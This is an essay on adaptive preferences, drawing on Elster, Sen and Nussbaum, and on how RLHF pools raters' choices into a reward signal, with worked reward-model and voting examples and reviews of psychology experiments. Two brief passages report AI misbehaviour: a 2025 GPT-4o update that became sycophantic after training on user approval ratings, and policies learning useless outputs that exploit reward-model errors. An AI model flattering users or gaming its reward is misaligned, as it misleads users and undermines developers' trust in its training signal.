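# Adaptive preferences and the pooling of human feedback for AI

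## How raters' choices are pooled into one training signal

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds because of what she can or cannot get. The standard example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and concludes that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, an essay of 1982, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked why a society should decide by what its members want if their wants have simply adjusted to the options they already had. In *The Market and the Forum*, he explained that an economist who looks only at how individuals rank their options will find that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, since he thinks them sour. But the fox thinks them sour only because he expects to go without, so his opinion is a poor justification for giving the grapes to someone else.

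Elster's question was about politics, but it also applies to training AI systems. Developers show people pairs of AI outputs, record which one each person picks, and pool the picks into a single signal that changes the system for everybody. If some of those people have adjusted their wants to what they can get, the signal includes those adjusted wants too.

### From a pick to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use preferences where no right answer exists. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, gives typical cases: which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, which tone is kinder. Developers don't need preferences to check a sum or a computer program, because they can compare the sum with its solution and run the program's tests.

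*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model already trained to continue text and imitate good answers, and use it to generate two outputs for the same prompt. A rater, who may be a hired worker or an ordinary user, picks the one she likes better. The developers use many such picks, known as preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. They adjust it until the outputs raters picked tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over.

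The raters take no part in the next stage. The first model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the first model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the first model close to where it started. Without it, the first model would learn to produce useless outputs that score highly because of errors in the reward model.

The link between picks and numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If output A has reward rA and output B has reward rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

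P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

Now suppose that n raters compare the same two outputs and k of them pick A. Fitting the reward model means choosing the gap that makes these picks most probable, which is the gap that maximises

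k · log P + (n − k) · log(1 − P)

where P is the probability in the formula above. The maximum lies at P = k/n. Solving the formula for the gap then gives

rA − rB = log(k / (n − k))

For a single pair of outputs, A and B, the fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the pooled share of raters who picked A. If 70 raters in 100 pick A, the gap is log(70/30), or about 0.85. A real reward model computes the rewards of all outputs from one shared set of parameters, so it only approximates the gap given by each pair's pooled share.

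That share leaves out how torn each rater was and why they chose as they did. Seventy raters who would always pick A and thirty who would always pick B produce the same gap of 0.85 as a hundred torn raters who would each pick A seven times in ten. Perhaps twenty of the seventy picked A because they had long since given up on getting anything like B. If they had not given up, and had picked B, the split would have been even and the gap zero, so in this example A's whole advantage comes from people in the fox's position.

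### A collective choice without a vote

This procedure resembles a vote, though most raters probably don't think of themselves as voters. Many people rank some options, a rule combines their rankings, and the result applies even to people who ranked the options the other way. The effect on those people is easy to underrate because a reward gap of 0.85 looks like a mild lean towards A.

How mild it is depends on the penalty. In Rawat's solution, training ideally multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely and raters split 70–30 between them, as above. At λ = 1, the trained system produces A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. At λ = 0.5, it produces A about 84% of the time. At λ = 0.1, it produces B roughly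 once in 4,800 answers, although 30% of raters preferred B. A developer who sets λ for engineering reasons therefore also determines how often the system gives the answer the minority preferred.

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many individual rankings into one collective ranking, and several researchers now describe RLHF in its terms. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, objects that a single reward model trained on pooled feedback combines people's preferences by an implicit rule that nobody can inspect or debate. She cites a proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an output one point each time a voter ranks another output below it.

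Under the Borda count, an adaptive preference about one output can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose a hundred raters compare three outputs, each pair equally often. Sixty rank them A, C, B, and forty rank them B, C, A. Then A has 120 points, C has 100 and B has 80. Now suppose the sixty come to like C less because they have stopped expecting anything like it, and they rank the outputs A, B, C. A still has 120 points, but B now has 140 and wins, even though no rater has changed her mind between A and B and sixty still prefer A. A reward model that fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each output reverses the order of A and B in the same way.

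The match with the Borda count is not exact in practice. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, it holds only if developers sample the pairs evenly and the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly. A company unintentionally changes the rule if it shows raters too many long or controversial outputs, or sends different pairs to different groups of raters.

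Freedman proposes fitting a separate reward model to each rater and letting a jury of these models vote on candidate answers under an explicit voting rule. That would make the rule visible, but it wouldn't answer Elster, who objects to what goes into the rule. Social choice theory is famous for theorems showing that no rule can meet every reasonable demand at once, but Elster doesn't consider them decisive for his purpose. He focuses instead on how the theory takes voters' preferences as given and assumes that they are causally independent of the set of alternatives. The fox violates the second assumption because his ranking depends on his feasible set, which contains only the options he can actually obtain, not all those he can conceive of.

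The Bradley–Terry formula makes a similar assumption in RLHF by giving each output one fixed reward, regardless of what the rater has previously had access to. Lambert doubts that preferences are this stable, because they drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Random drift is a minor problem, since it tends to cancel out over many raters. Adaptation is more troublesome because people who live under the same limits are likely to adjust their preferences in the same direction, and collecting more data from the same people will not cancel out that shared shift.

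Unlike the fox in the fable, a rater can pick either of the outputs in front of her, so in one sense neither is out of reach. For adaptation to affect her pick, the limits she has adapted to must come from outside the comparison. They might come from what she can get in the rest of her life, if the outputs concern such things as wages or medical care, or from what earlier AI systems have led her to expect. Whether such limits change ratings is an empirical question that the mathematics of pooling cannot settle.

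### Who supplies the ratings now

RLHF began with hired raters, and companies still buy their work. According to Lambert, a typical contract costs about $500,000 and delivers the data in batches, and the buyer discards much of the early batches while the task is still being defined. Buyers and vendors also agree on detailed instructions. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, contained pages of guidance on ranking outputs by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

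Such instructions complicate Elster's question, because a rater who applies a company's rubric is judging what the rubric favors, and her own wants may hardly affect her choice. Lambert treats it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. The worry about adaptive preferences is strongest where the instructions don't settle the choice and the rater relies on what she herself would like to receive.

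Ordinary users rate answers without a rubric. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals at once, which measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, and it concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal. Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. A small number of users had tried the update beforehand, and their favourable response helped persuade OpenAI to release it despite the doubts of some expert testers.

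Elster's distinction between the market and the forum applies here. Elster argues that it is reasonable to let a consumer's wishes decide what she gets in a market, to the extent that her options differ only in how they affect her. In the forum, where citizens decide together, the options also affect other people, who may fairly object to a decision based on defective preferences. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating an answer to her own question, much as a consumer would, but once the rating is used in training, it changes the answers that other people get. Very few users can have this effect in mind when they rate an answer.

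Developers have also moved part of the rating from people to AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares outputs using a short list of written principles, and its comparisons replace human judgments about harmlessness. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a much longer constitution, released on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

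People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which followed in September, Anthropic states that the training data may include user data from feedback or bug reports. It is unclear from either document how much weight human ratings carry, and "may include" could mean almost none. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline, and outsiders have no good way to estimate how much of that data comes from people.

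AI feedback does not necessarily remove the problem. Rawat notes that when a model does the ranking, the preferences in the data no longer come from a sample of people. They come from whatever did the labelling, including the written principles and the labelling model's own training. If that training used human comparisons, adaptive preferences can still enter indirectly. Whoever wrote the principles also had views about what users can reasonably expect. Still, the more a developer relies on principles and checkable answers, the less of the training signal Elster's question applies to directly.

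### The argument from adaptation

Elster's question becomes a four-step argument when applied to the part of the training signal that human ratings supply. The steps are two claims about what preferences are worth, one factual claim, and a conclusion. In the conclusion, taking a rating at face value means counting it the same as any other, regardless of what produced it, as the share k/n does.

1. Pooling treats a rater's preference for an output as a reason to make the AI system produce it.
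2. A preference that adaptation has produced is a weaker reason than the same preference would be if it had arisen in another way.
3. Adaptation has produced some of the ratings on which developers train AI systems.
4. Developers should therefore not take those ratings at face value.

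## Elster on sour grapes

The argument's second step is that a preference counts for less if adaptation produced it. We can't judge that claim without knowing what adaptation is, because many harmless changes of mind look just like it. A woman who stops wanting a promotion after her employer freezes promotions may have resigned herself to not getting one. She may instead have found out what the job involves, or decided on reflection that she would rather keep her evenings free. Elster devotes the first part of *Sour grapes* to distinguishing such cases.

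Elster calls the phenomenon adaptive preference formation and describes it as a causal process that works "behind my back". People find it hard to live with many wants they cannot satisfy, and they can escape the tension by coming to think less of whatever is out of reach. Elster's example of such a process is the reduction of cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who developed the idea in the 1950s, held that people feel discomfort when their attitudes conflict and change one of them to relieve it. They don't choose the change and may never notice it.

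### Mechanisms that resemble adaptation

Learning is the easiest to confuse with adaptation. Elster considers a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the countryside. On the standard economic view, moving him to the city would make him worse off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had replied that such reluctance usually comes from past experience and may fade after the move, so a planner need not treat it as permanent. Elster distinguishes two reasons it might fade. The labourer may discover that he enjoys the city, in which case he has learned something that returning to the farm would not by itself undo. Or he may merely resign himself to the city, and then his old preference would come back if he returned.

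Adaptation is therefore reversible in a way that learning is not. Elster admits that irreversibility is an imperfect sign of learning, since addiction can also be irreversible and people sometimes lose what they have learned. But the difference matters to a utilitarian, who thinks society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. She can account for learning by giving more weight to people who have tried both ways of life. This doesn't help with adaptation, because if the labourer prefers the farm whenever he is on the farm and the city whenever he is in the city, his preferences give her no reason to put him in either place.

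Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some people marry partly because they want a barrier against leaving each other on a whim. Their wants then match their options, as the fox's do, but the want led to the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction produces the want. Elster notes that precommitment can turn into adaptation, because a couple who married for love may later stay in love only because leaving is hard. He makes the same point about politics, following the historian Paul Veyne. Subjects may come to glorify their rulers because they have already submitted, so their admiration doesn't explain or justify the submission.

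Elster argues that people reach such contentment on their own, because they find constant frustration intolerable and adapt for their own relief. The social theorist Steven Lukes, by contrast, called it the supreme exercise of power to get other people to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but he denies that this benefit explains the subjects' wants. He also doubts that rulers could produce this contentment deliberately. He therefore distinguishes adaptation, which arises within the person, from manipulation by others. A company could likewise have customers who expect very little from it without anyone having tried to lower their expectations.

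Character planning is the deliberate version of what the fox does. Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza have advised people to shape their desires to fit their circumstances. Someone who takes this advice sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. She acts on a desire about her own desires, whereas in adaptation an unconscious drive changes what a person wants. The results can differ too. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. It also usually works by downgrading what is out of reach, while a character planner tries to value what she has more highly. In Elster's example, a man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. In general, though, Elster thinks one can tell the two apart only by looking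 at how the desire arose. Luc Bovens and Ben Colburn have since proposed amendments to this part of his account.

Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation, while adaptation changes how much she values it. An employee who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, in which case he misperceives the facts. If he tells himself that the top job isn't worth having, he has come to value it less. The fable illustrates this contrast awkwardly, because a fox who believes that ripe grapes are sour is mistaken about the grapes. Elster concedes this about the French version, in which the fox calls them too green. A clearer case of adaptation would be a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer likes sweet things.

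Elster also describes the opposite pattern, counteradaptive preferences, in which a person prefers whatever he lacks, such as London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Such preferences can be ruinous, as in a case Elster borrows from the economist von Weizsäcker. A person owns two goods and accepts any trade that gives him more of the scarcer one. He starts with 1/2 of one good and 3/2 of the other, then moves to 3/4 and 1/2, then to 1/4 and 3/4, then to 3/8 and 1/4. Each trade raises the scarcer good by half and cuts the other by two-thirds. After three trades his total has fallen from 2 to 0.625, although he regarded every trade as an improvement.

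Even so, Elster finds counteradaptive preferences less troubling for ethics, because a person who stops craving whatever she lacks gains both autonomy and welfare. Someone who stops adapting her preferences to what she can get may gain autonomy but become less happy, since she now wants things she cannot have. Elster's argument against utilitarianism depends on this possibility.

### The reversal test

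The process behind a want is usually hidden, so Elster looks for outward signs. In the case of freedom, if someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped her want. This test is less useful for welfare, since people are nearly always free not to consume something. He therefore offers a looser rule that the larger a person's feasible set is, and the further her wants go beyond it, the less likely that set is to have shaped her wants. One may suspect adaptation if the thing she wants most, out of everything she can conceive of, is something she can already get, though this would also be true of a successful Stoic.

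To separate the Stoic from the fox, Elster tentatively proposes a formal condition, the reversal test. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when her feasible set is S₁, and x P₂ y if she does so when it is S₂. Her preferences pass the test if there are no options x and y, feasible or not, for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A preference may weaken into indifference, and indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference may not reverse. A person has no need to make fine distinctions among options she has lost, and may need to start making them among options she has gained, but neither gives her a reason to reverse an old ranking. When the fox gives up on the grapes, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries over strawberries to preferring strawberries.

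Elster's main example is a prison camp. Let x be life as a free civilian, y life as a camp prisoner and z life as a camp guard. While a man is free, all three are open to him, and he ranks them x, y, z. He would rather be a prisoner than guard other prisoners. Once he is in the camp, only y and z remain open, and he comes to rank them z, x, y. He still prefers freedom to imprisonment, but the guard's life has moved from last place to first, which reverses two strict preferences, so he fails the test. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with a "truly Stoic mastery of self".

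The test has two limits that matter for pooling. First, learning can also reverse a strict preference, as when a labourer moves to the city and discovers that he likes it. One would have to send him back to the farm to find out whether he had learned or adapted. Second, the test needs rankings from the same person under two feasible sets. Ordinary preference data records what a rater picked on one occasion, given the options she had in her life at the time, so even a million such picks can't show whether a rater's preferences changed when her options did.

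Pooling can also turn mild adaptation into a reversal that no individual has undergone. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 prefer output B and 40 prefer output A. The 60 then lose hope of getting anything like B and become indifferent, so they pick at random and split evenly. A now wins by 70 to 30. The reward model therefore ranks A above B, even though every rater passes Elster's test because nobody's strict preference has reversed.

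Elster's condition also does not specify how the preference changes. *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, a paper on how logicians model preference change, concludes that their existing theories do not account well for adaptive preferences.

### The Industrial Revolution argument

None of this yet shows that adaptation makes a preference a worse basis for social decisions. To argue for that, Elster turns to historians' long debate over whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was good for the people who lived through it. Historians compare wages, mortality, illness and employment between 1750 and 1850. Elster thinks they are right to, but adds that anyone concerned with welfare must also ask what people wanted. If wants grew faster than the means of satisfying them, people could have become both richer and less satisfied.

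Elster imagines three states of society. Industrialisation has not begun in x but has in y. In z, which nobody has reached, its benefits are larger or more widely shared. People's wants depend on which state they live in. People with pre-industrial wants rank x first, while people with industrial wants rank z first, y second and x last. For utilitarians who think satisfaction can be added up, Elster also supposes that people in x with their old wants are more satisfied in total than people in y with their new ones. The following totals are invented, but they meet all his conditions.

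| Total satisfaction, judged by | State x | State y | State z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Industrial wants | 4 | 7 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people score 10 before industrialisation and 7 afterwards, and a return to pre-industrial life would bring them down to 4. They say, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", but they would be miserable if they had to give the things up.

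An ordinal utilitarian uses only people's rankings, without assuming that anyone can measure or compare how satisfied they are. The old rankings put x above y and the new ones put y above x, so she cannot recommend either, because she has no way to choose between the two sets of rankings. A developer would face a similar problem with two reward models, one trained on picks people made before a new product changed what they wanted and the other on picks made afterwards. Each model would give a higher score to the world its raters lived in, and the developer could not tell from the picks alone which model to use.

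A cardinal utilitarian adds up satisfaction, so she can compare 10 with 7 and recommend x. Elster finds this unacceptable because, on her theory, the smallest loss of satisfaction outweighs any gain in autonomy, and he thinks that cannot always be right. He argues that we would not want a government to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. He sides with Friedrich Engels, who called the cosy life of pre-industrial labourers "not worthy of human beings".

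Elster does not hold that the best life is one of acquiring ever more goods, and he accepts that beyond some point pursuing them becomes an addiction. He denies only that Britain had reached that point early in its industrialisation. He also says that frustration can be worth having when it is an indispensable part of becoming autonomous, a weaker claim than that adaptive preferences never count.

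Elster's argument against the ordinal utilitarian is stronger than his argument against the cardinal utilitarian. The ordinal utilitarian's inability to reach a verdict follows from her own theory, and she cannot escape it without using more information than rankings contain. The objection to the cardinal utilitarian rests on an intuition. She can reject that intuition and say that contented people in x were better off. Elster grants that the role of intuitions in ethics is poorly understood, although he sees no way to do without them. He also says that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list mechanisms that make a want less than autonomous, including adaptation, but he cannot promise that a want free of all of them would be autonomous. So his case against the cardinal utilitarian depends on whether one thinks it matters how people come to want things, apart from how satisfied they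 are.

Elster himself identifies another weakness, which he calls a gap. It concerns a finding in *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the United States Army, that frustration about promotion was greater in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to the excessive hopes that frequent promotions had given soldiers. Elster suggests that soldiers with little chance of promotion may have stopped wanting it, and that better chances released them from this adaptation.

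A utilitarian can treat these explanations differently. She can reasonably leave frustration out of her total if it comes from excessive hopes, because it rests on a mistake. If it comes from wanting more, she can leave it out only by judging some wants to be better than others, which her theory doesn't allow. Suppose people in y were frustrated mainly because they had expected too much. With accurate expectations, they might have scored 11 instead of 7. The cardinal utilitarian would then have recommended y, and Elster's counterexample would have failed.

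Elster concedes that these sources of frustration are hard to separate. People who want something more come to think it likelier, which makes them want it still more. He replies that a moral theory should not depend on an empirical accident of this kind, and that even people who know exactly how small their chances are may be acutely dissatisfied. He is not fully confident in either reply and leaves readers to judge how serious the difficulty is. The first reply seems better, since a counterexample to a moral theory only has to be possible. But it offers little help in applying the argument to actual people, because then it matters a great deal whether they are disappointed or have begun to want more.

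Elster concludes that "ethics needs history". The satisfaction of someone who has given up may be indistinguishable, however it is measured, from the satisfaction of someone who has what she autonomously wants. To tell them apart, one has to know how their wants arose. Elster compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of justice, on which one cannot tell whether a distribution is just without knowing how people came to own what they have. He considers tracking people's preferences over time to find those whose wants shift whenever their options do, but thinks this would be crude at best, since a person may adapt in one period of her life and not in another. Elster points out that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism, since even John Rawls's theory of justice, which distributes basic goods such as income and liberty instead of satisfaction, relies on people's preferences to compare some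 bundles of those goods.

### Experiments on adaptation

Elster offered his essay as philosophy and supported its psychological claims with history and anecdote. Psychologists have since tested whether people come to value things less as their chances of getting them fall. Psychologists had long known that people tend to rate likely events as desirable. In one study of 39 possible future events, ratings of likelihood and desirability had an average correlation of 0.54. But that could mean either that people come to like the events they expect or that wanting an event makes them think it more likely.

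In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) changed people's expectations and measured the effect on their preferences. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five versions of a forecast attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore through a tie to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated on a nine-point scale how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

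Republicans rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when the forecast gave him a better chance of winning. They did the same for a Gore presidency, even though they opposed him, an effect that Kay and colleagues call "sweet lemons". Democrats rated a Gore presidency as less desirable as his chances fell. Voters with no party showed no such trend for either candidate.

People can also infer from a forecast of the vote what other voters think, so participants in the first experiment may have adopted the majority's opinion. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees expected a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was a rise or a cut, very large or very small, and 20%, 50% or 80% likely. Students rated large cuts as less desirable when the cuts were less likely, and large rises as less undesirable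 when the rises were more likely. The likelihood of small changes had no detectable effect on their ratings.

These results support Elster's main point, since changing what people expected to get changed how much they wanted it. They fit less well with his view that adaptation usually means devaluing what is out of reach, and that thinking better of what one has is more typical of character planning. Kay and colleagues found both effects, and the second is unlikely to have been character planning, since it appeared while students were filling in a questionnaire. The experiments do not meet the reversal test. Students rated tuition cuts above rises throughout, and each student answered under only one forecast, so the experiments could not show anyone's ranking reversing. The groups were also small, with about 17 students for each version of the tuition question.

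The null results may be the most informative for training data, since adaptation appeared only when people had a stake in the outcome. Kay and colleagues describe two earlier studies that fit this pattern. One found that people with poor odds in a lottery thought less of the prize, but only if the prize was large. The other, by McGuire and McGuire, found no adaptation, perhaps because its questions were about things like the price of sports tickets. A rater who compares two summaries of a news article probably has as little at stake as someone asked about ticket prices.

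Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies of how people's attitudes change once an expected change takes effect, which the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes in more detail. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles viewed the ban more favourably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. In another study, Americans were surveyed twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. They viewed his presidency more favourably once it had begun. Even people who had wanted another candidate, or who thought he performed badly at the inauguration, tended to shift in this way. Learning is an unlikely explanation, because three days is a short time to learn much about a presidency and what these people had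 seen of it had not impressed them.

Laurin's remaining study concerns perceiving rather than valuing, in Elster's terms. Smokers in Ontario estimated how much of their smoking took place in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who answered again after a ban on smoking there took effect gave lower estimates of how much they had smoked in those places before the ban, while those who answered again just before it did not revise their estimates. This change in memory makes the ban seem less of a loss, but it is weak evidence about whether smokers had come to want the ban. The size of such shifts also seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, while the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

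*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports the experiments closest to the fable, six studies with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants took a practice version of a cognitive test. As the team explained in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half the participants, falsely, that they had scored in the bottom 20% and told the other half that they had scored in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how they would feel if they reached the top 10% on the real test.

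People who believed they had failed predicted that a top score would bring them less happiness than the other group predicted. They also said that the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success. The researchers then gave everyone a top score, and both groups were equally happy. The effect held up in two preregistered replications. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted even after a poor start that a big improvement would please them.

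Sjåstad and colleagues present this as adaptive preference, and their experiments do show people talking themselves out of a goal. But the participants' mistake was in predicting their own feelings. In Elster's terms, that is closer to a mistaken belief than to a changed want, and a utilitarian can deal with mistaken beliefs by counting how happy people would actually be. Elster's harder case is the person who has stopped wanting the thing so completely that getting it would bring her no pleasure.

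Some of the theory behind this research has done badly in recent replications. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss their failure to reproduce one of the major experimental set-ups in dissonance research and agree with critics that one failure does not disprove the theory. This uncertainty doesn't undermine Elster's account, because he needs only some causal process that people don't direct and mentions dissonance as an example.

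System justification theory, on which Kay and colleagues also drew, holds that people are motivated to defend the social order they live under. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that two preregistered experiments in Japan in 2026 found no evidence of an effect that Kay and others had reported in 2005 for people whose social system was under threat.

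Some system justification theorists expected disadvantaged people to defend the existing order more than others do, because they have the most to explain away. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* reports that Brandt tested this in 2013 with survey data from the United States and many other countries. The average effect was mostly close to zero or in the opposite direction. This counts against assuming that the people with the fewest options have adapted the most. However, Brandt studied support for the social system, and a person can think her society unjust and still have stopped hoping for a better job.

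## Sen and Nussbaum on wants adjusted to deprivation

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many people in lasting hardship never wanted what they lack. They grew up without schooling or a doctor, as did everyone they knew, and it may never have occurred to them to want either. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people like these, most of them poor women in India.

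### Satisfaction as a measure of welfare

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, starts from population counts, which can reveal a deprivation even if nobody complains of it. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had 93. At the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women.

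Interviews were less informative. Observers often remarked that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her own welfare, or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such a society. Sen replies that a woman who goes hungry is worse off whether or not she thinks her interests are separate from her family's. If she doesn't, she is also less likely to object when others in the family get more, so the inequality lasts. He writes that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". He also expects such attitudes to change when women take paid work or become politically active.

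Sen's main target is utilitarianism, which measures how well off people are by their happiness or by how far their desires are satisfied. Deprived people may not know that their society could change, may have lost hope that it will, or may accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible, since this spares them disappointment. But as a result, utilitarian measures hardly reflect their deprivation. Suppose one woman wants five things and gets four, while another wants sixteen and gets eight. Judged by the share of desires satisfied, the first woman is better off, at 80% against 50%, although she has half as much.

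Sen proposes looking instead at a person's capabilities, her real opportunities to do or be things of value. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He repeated the argument in later books, including *Development as Freedom* (1999).

A utilitarian can reply to Sen, as to Elster, that contented people are well off. Sen's argument therefore depends on the claim that hunger and illness are bad for a person however she feels about them. That is easier to accept than Elster's claim about autonomy. One can doubt that pre-industrial labourers were worse off for wanting little, but few people would say that an underfed woman is doing well because she no longer minds being hungry.

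### Low wants and household bargaining

Sen takes account of what women think about their own interests because he believes it affects how much they get. He treats a household as a bargain in which both partners gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, measuring each person's gain against what they would have if cooperation broke down. Sen objects that this model assumes people see their own interests clearly. He suggests that one could apply Nash's rule to each partner's interests as that partner perceives them.

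An invented example shows how much this can matter. A wife and husband divide 10 units of food, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If she gets x and each cares only about their own share, Nash's rule maximises x(10 − x), which gives x = 5. Now suppose she has learned to put three-quarters of her concern on her own share and one-quarter on his, while he still cares only about his own. The rule now maximises

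(¾x + ¼(10 − x)) · (10 − x)

which gives x = 2.5. Her share halves, although she needs as much food as before and would be no worse off than before if they failed to agree.

Sen thinks such disadvantages reinforce themselves. The partner who does well in one period tends to get the education and outside work that strengthen his position in the next. The wife's modest wants therefore partly result from the unequal division and partly cause it, so they are a poor justification for it.

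### The Bengal health survey

Sen's evidence includes a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum, citing Sen in *Women and Human Development*, reports that 45.6% of the widowers surveyed rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective of the two categories. Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that the utilitarian calculus "gives sanctity to that distortion".

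The gap is enormous, but it would be evidence of adaptation only if the widows were at least as ill as the widowers. Nussbaum supports this by pointing out that widows in general were deprived, but gives no medical findings about the widows in the survey. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports, from much later figures, that about 55% of Indian women aged sixty and over were widows and about 15% of men that age were widowers. He attributes the difference partly to husbands being six years older than their wives. If the pattern was similar in 1944, the widows would have been a broad cross-section of older women and the widowers a smaller and perhaps less typical group. Healthy widowers may also have been more likely to remarry, leaving the sicker ones in the survey.

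Sen himself found a similar problem in another survey of the same famine, by Das. Das asked people receiving cooked food as relief which of their relatives had died, and found that more men had died than women. But women seem to have been over-represented among the people he asked. A woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family because she has a husband, so the dead relatives she could report were more likely to be men. More complete data indicated that the ratio of male to female deaths was about the same in the famine as in normal times.

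The health ratings also have explanations other than adaptation. Nussbaum observes that oppressed women often speak differently around their oppressors than with people they trust, so some widows may have felt ill but not told the interviewer. She also notes that privileged people get used to being cared for and may be unusually discontented when their carer is gone. Part of the gap could therefore come from widowers who missed their wives' care and rated their own health harshly.

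The widows' ratings would be misleading whether they had low standards of health or were merely reluctant to complain, so the difference hardly matters for Sen's purpose. It does matter for the study of adaptive preferences, because a widow who hides her illness has not stopped wanting to be well. If the widows really were healthier than the widowers, the survey supports neither Sen's criticism nor a claim about adaptation.

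### Nussbaum's cases and her list

Nussbaum draws on conversations with Indian women whose wants had changed, or might have been expected to change. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. She did not complain about conditions at work or at home, because she saw no prospect of changing them.

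The third case is a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had known no other way of living and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. After a government awareness programme, they began to protect their food from flies and to demand that the local authorities provide clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

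Nussbaum distinguishes two changes in these stories. A woman may first come to see that her situation is bad, and then that she has a right to something better. Vasanti needed only the second change, because she had always hated the abuse. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh needed both, which is why Nussbaum regards their adaptation as deeper.

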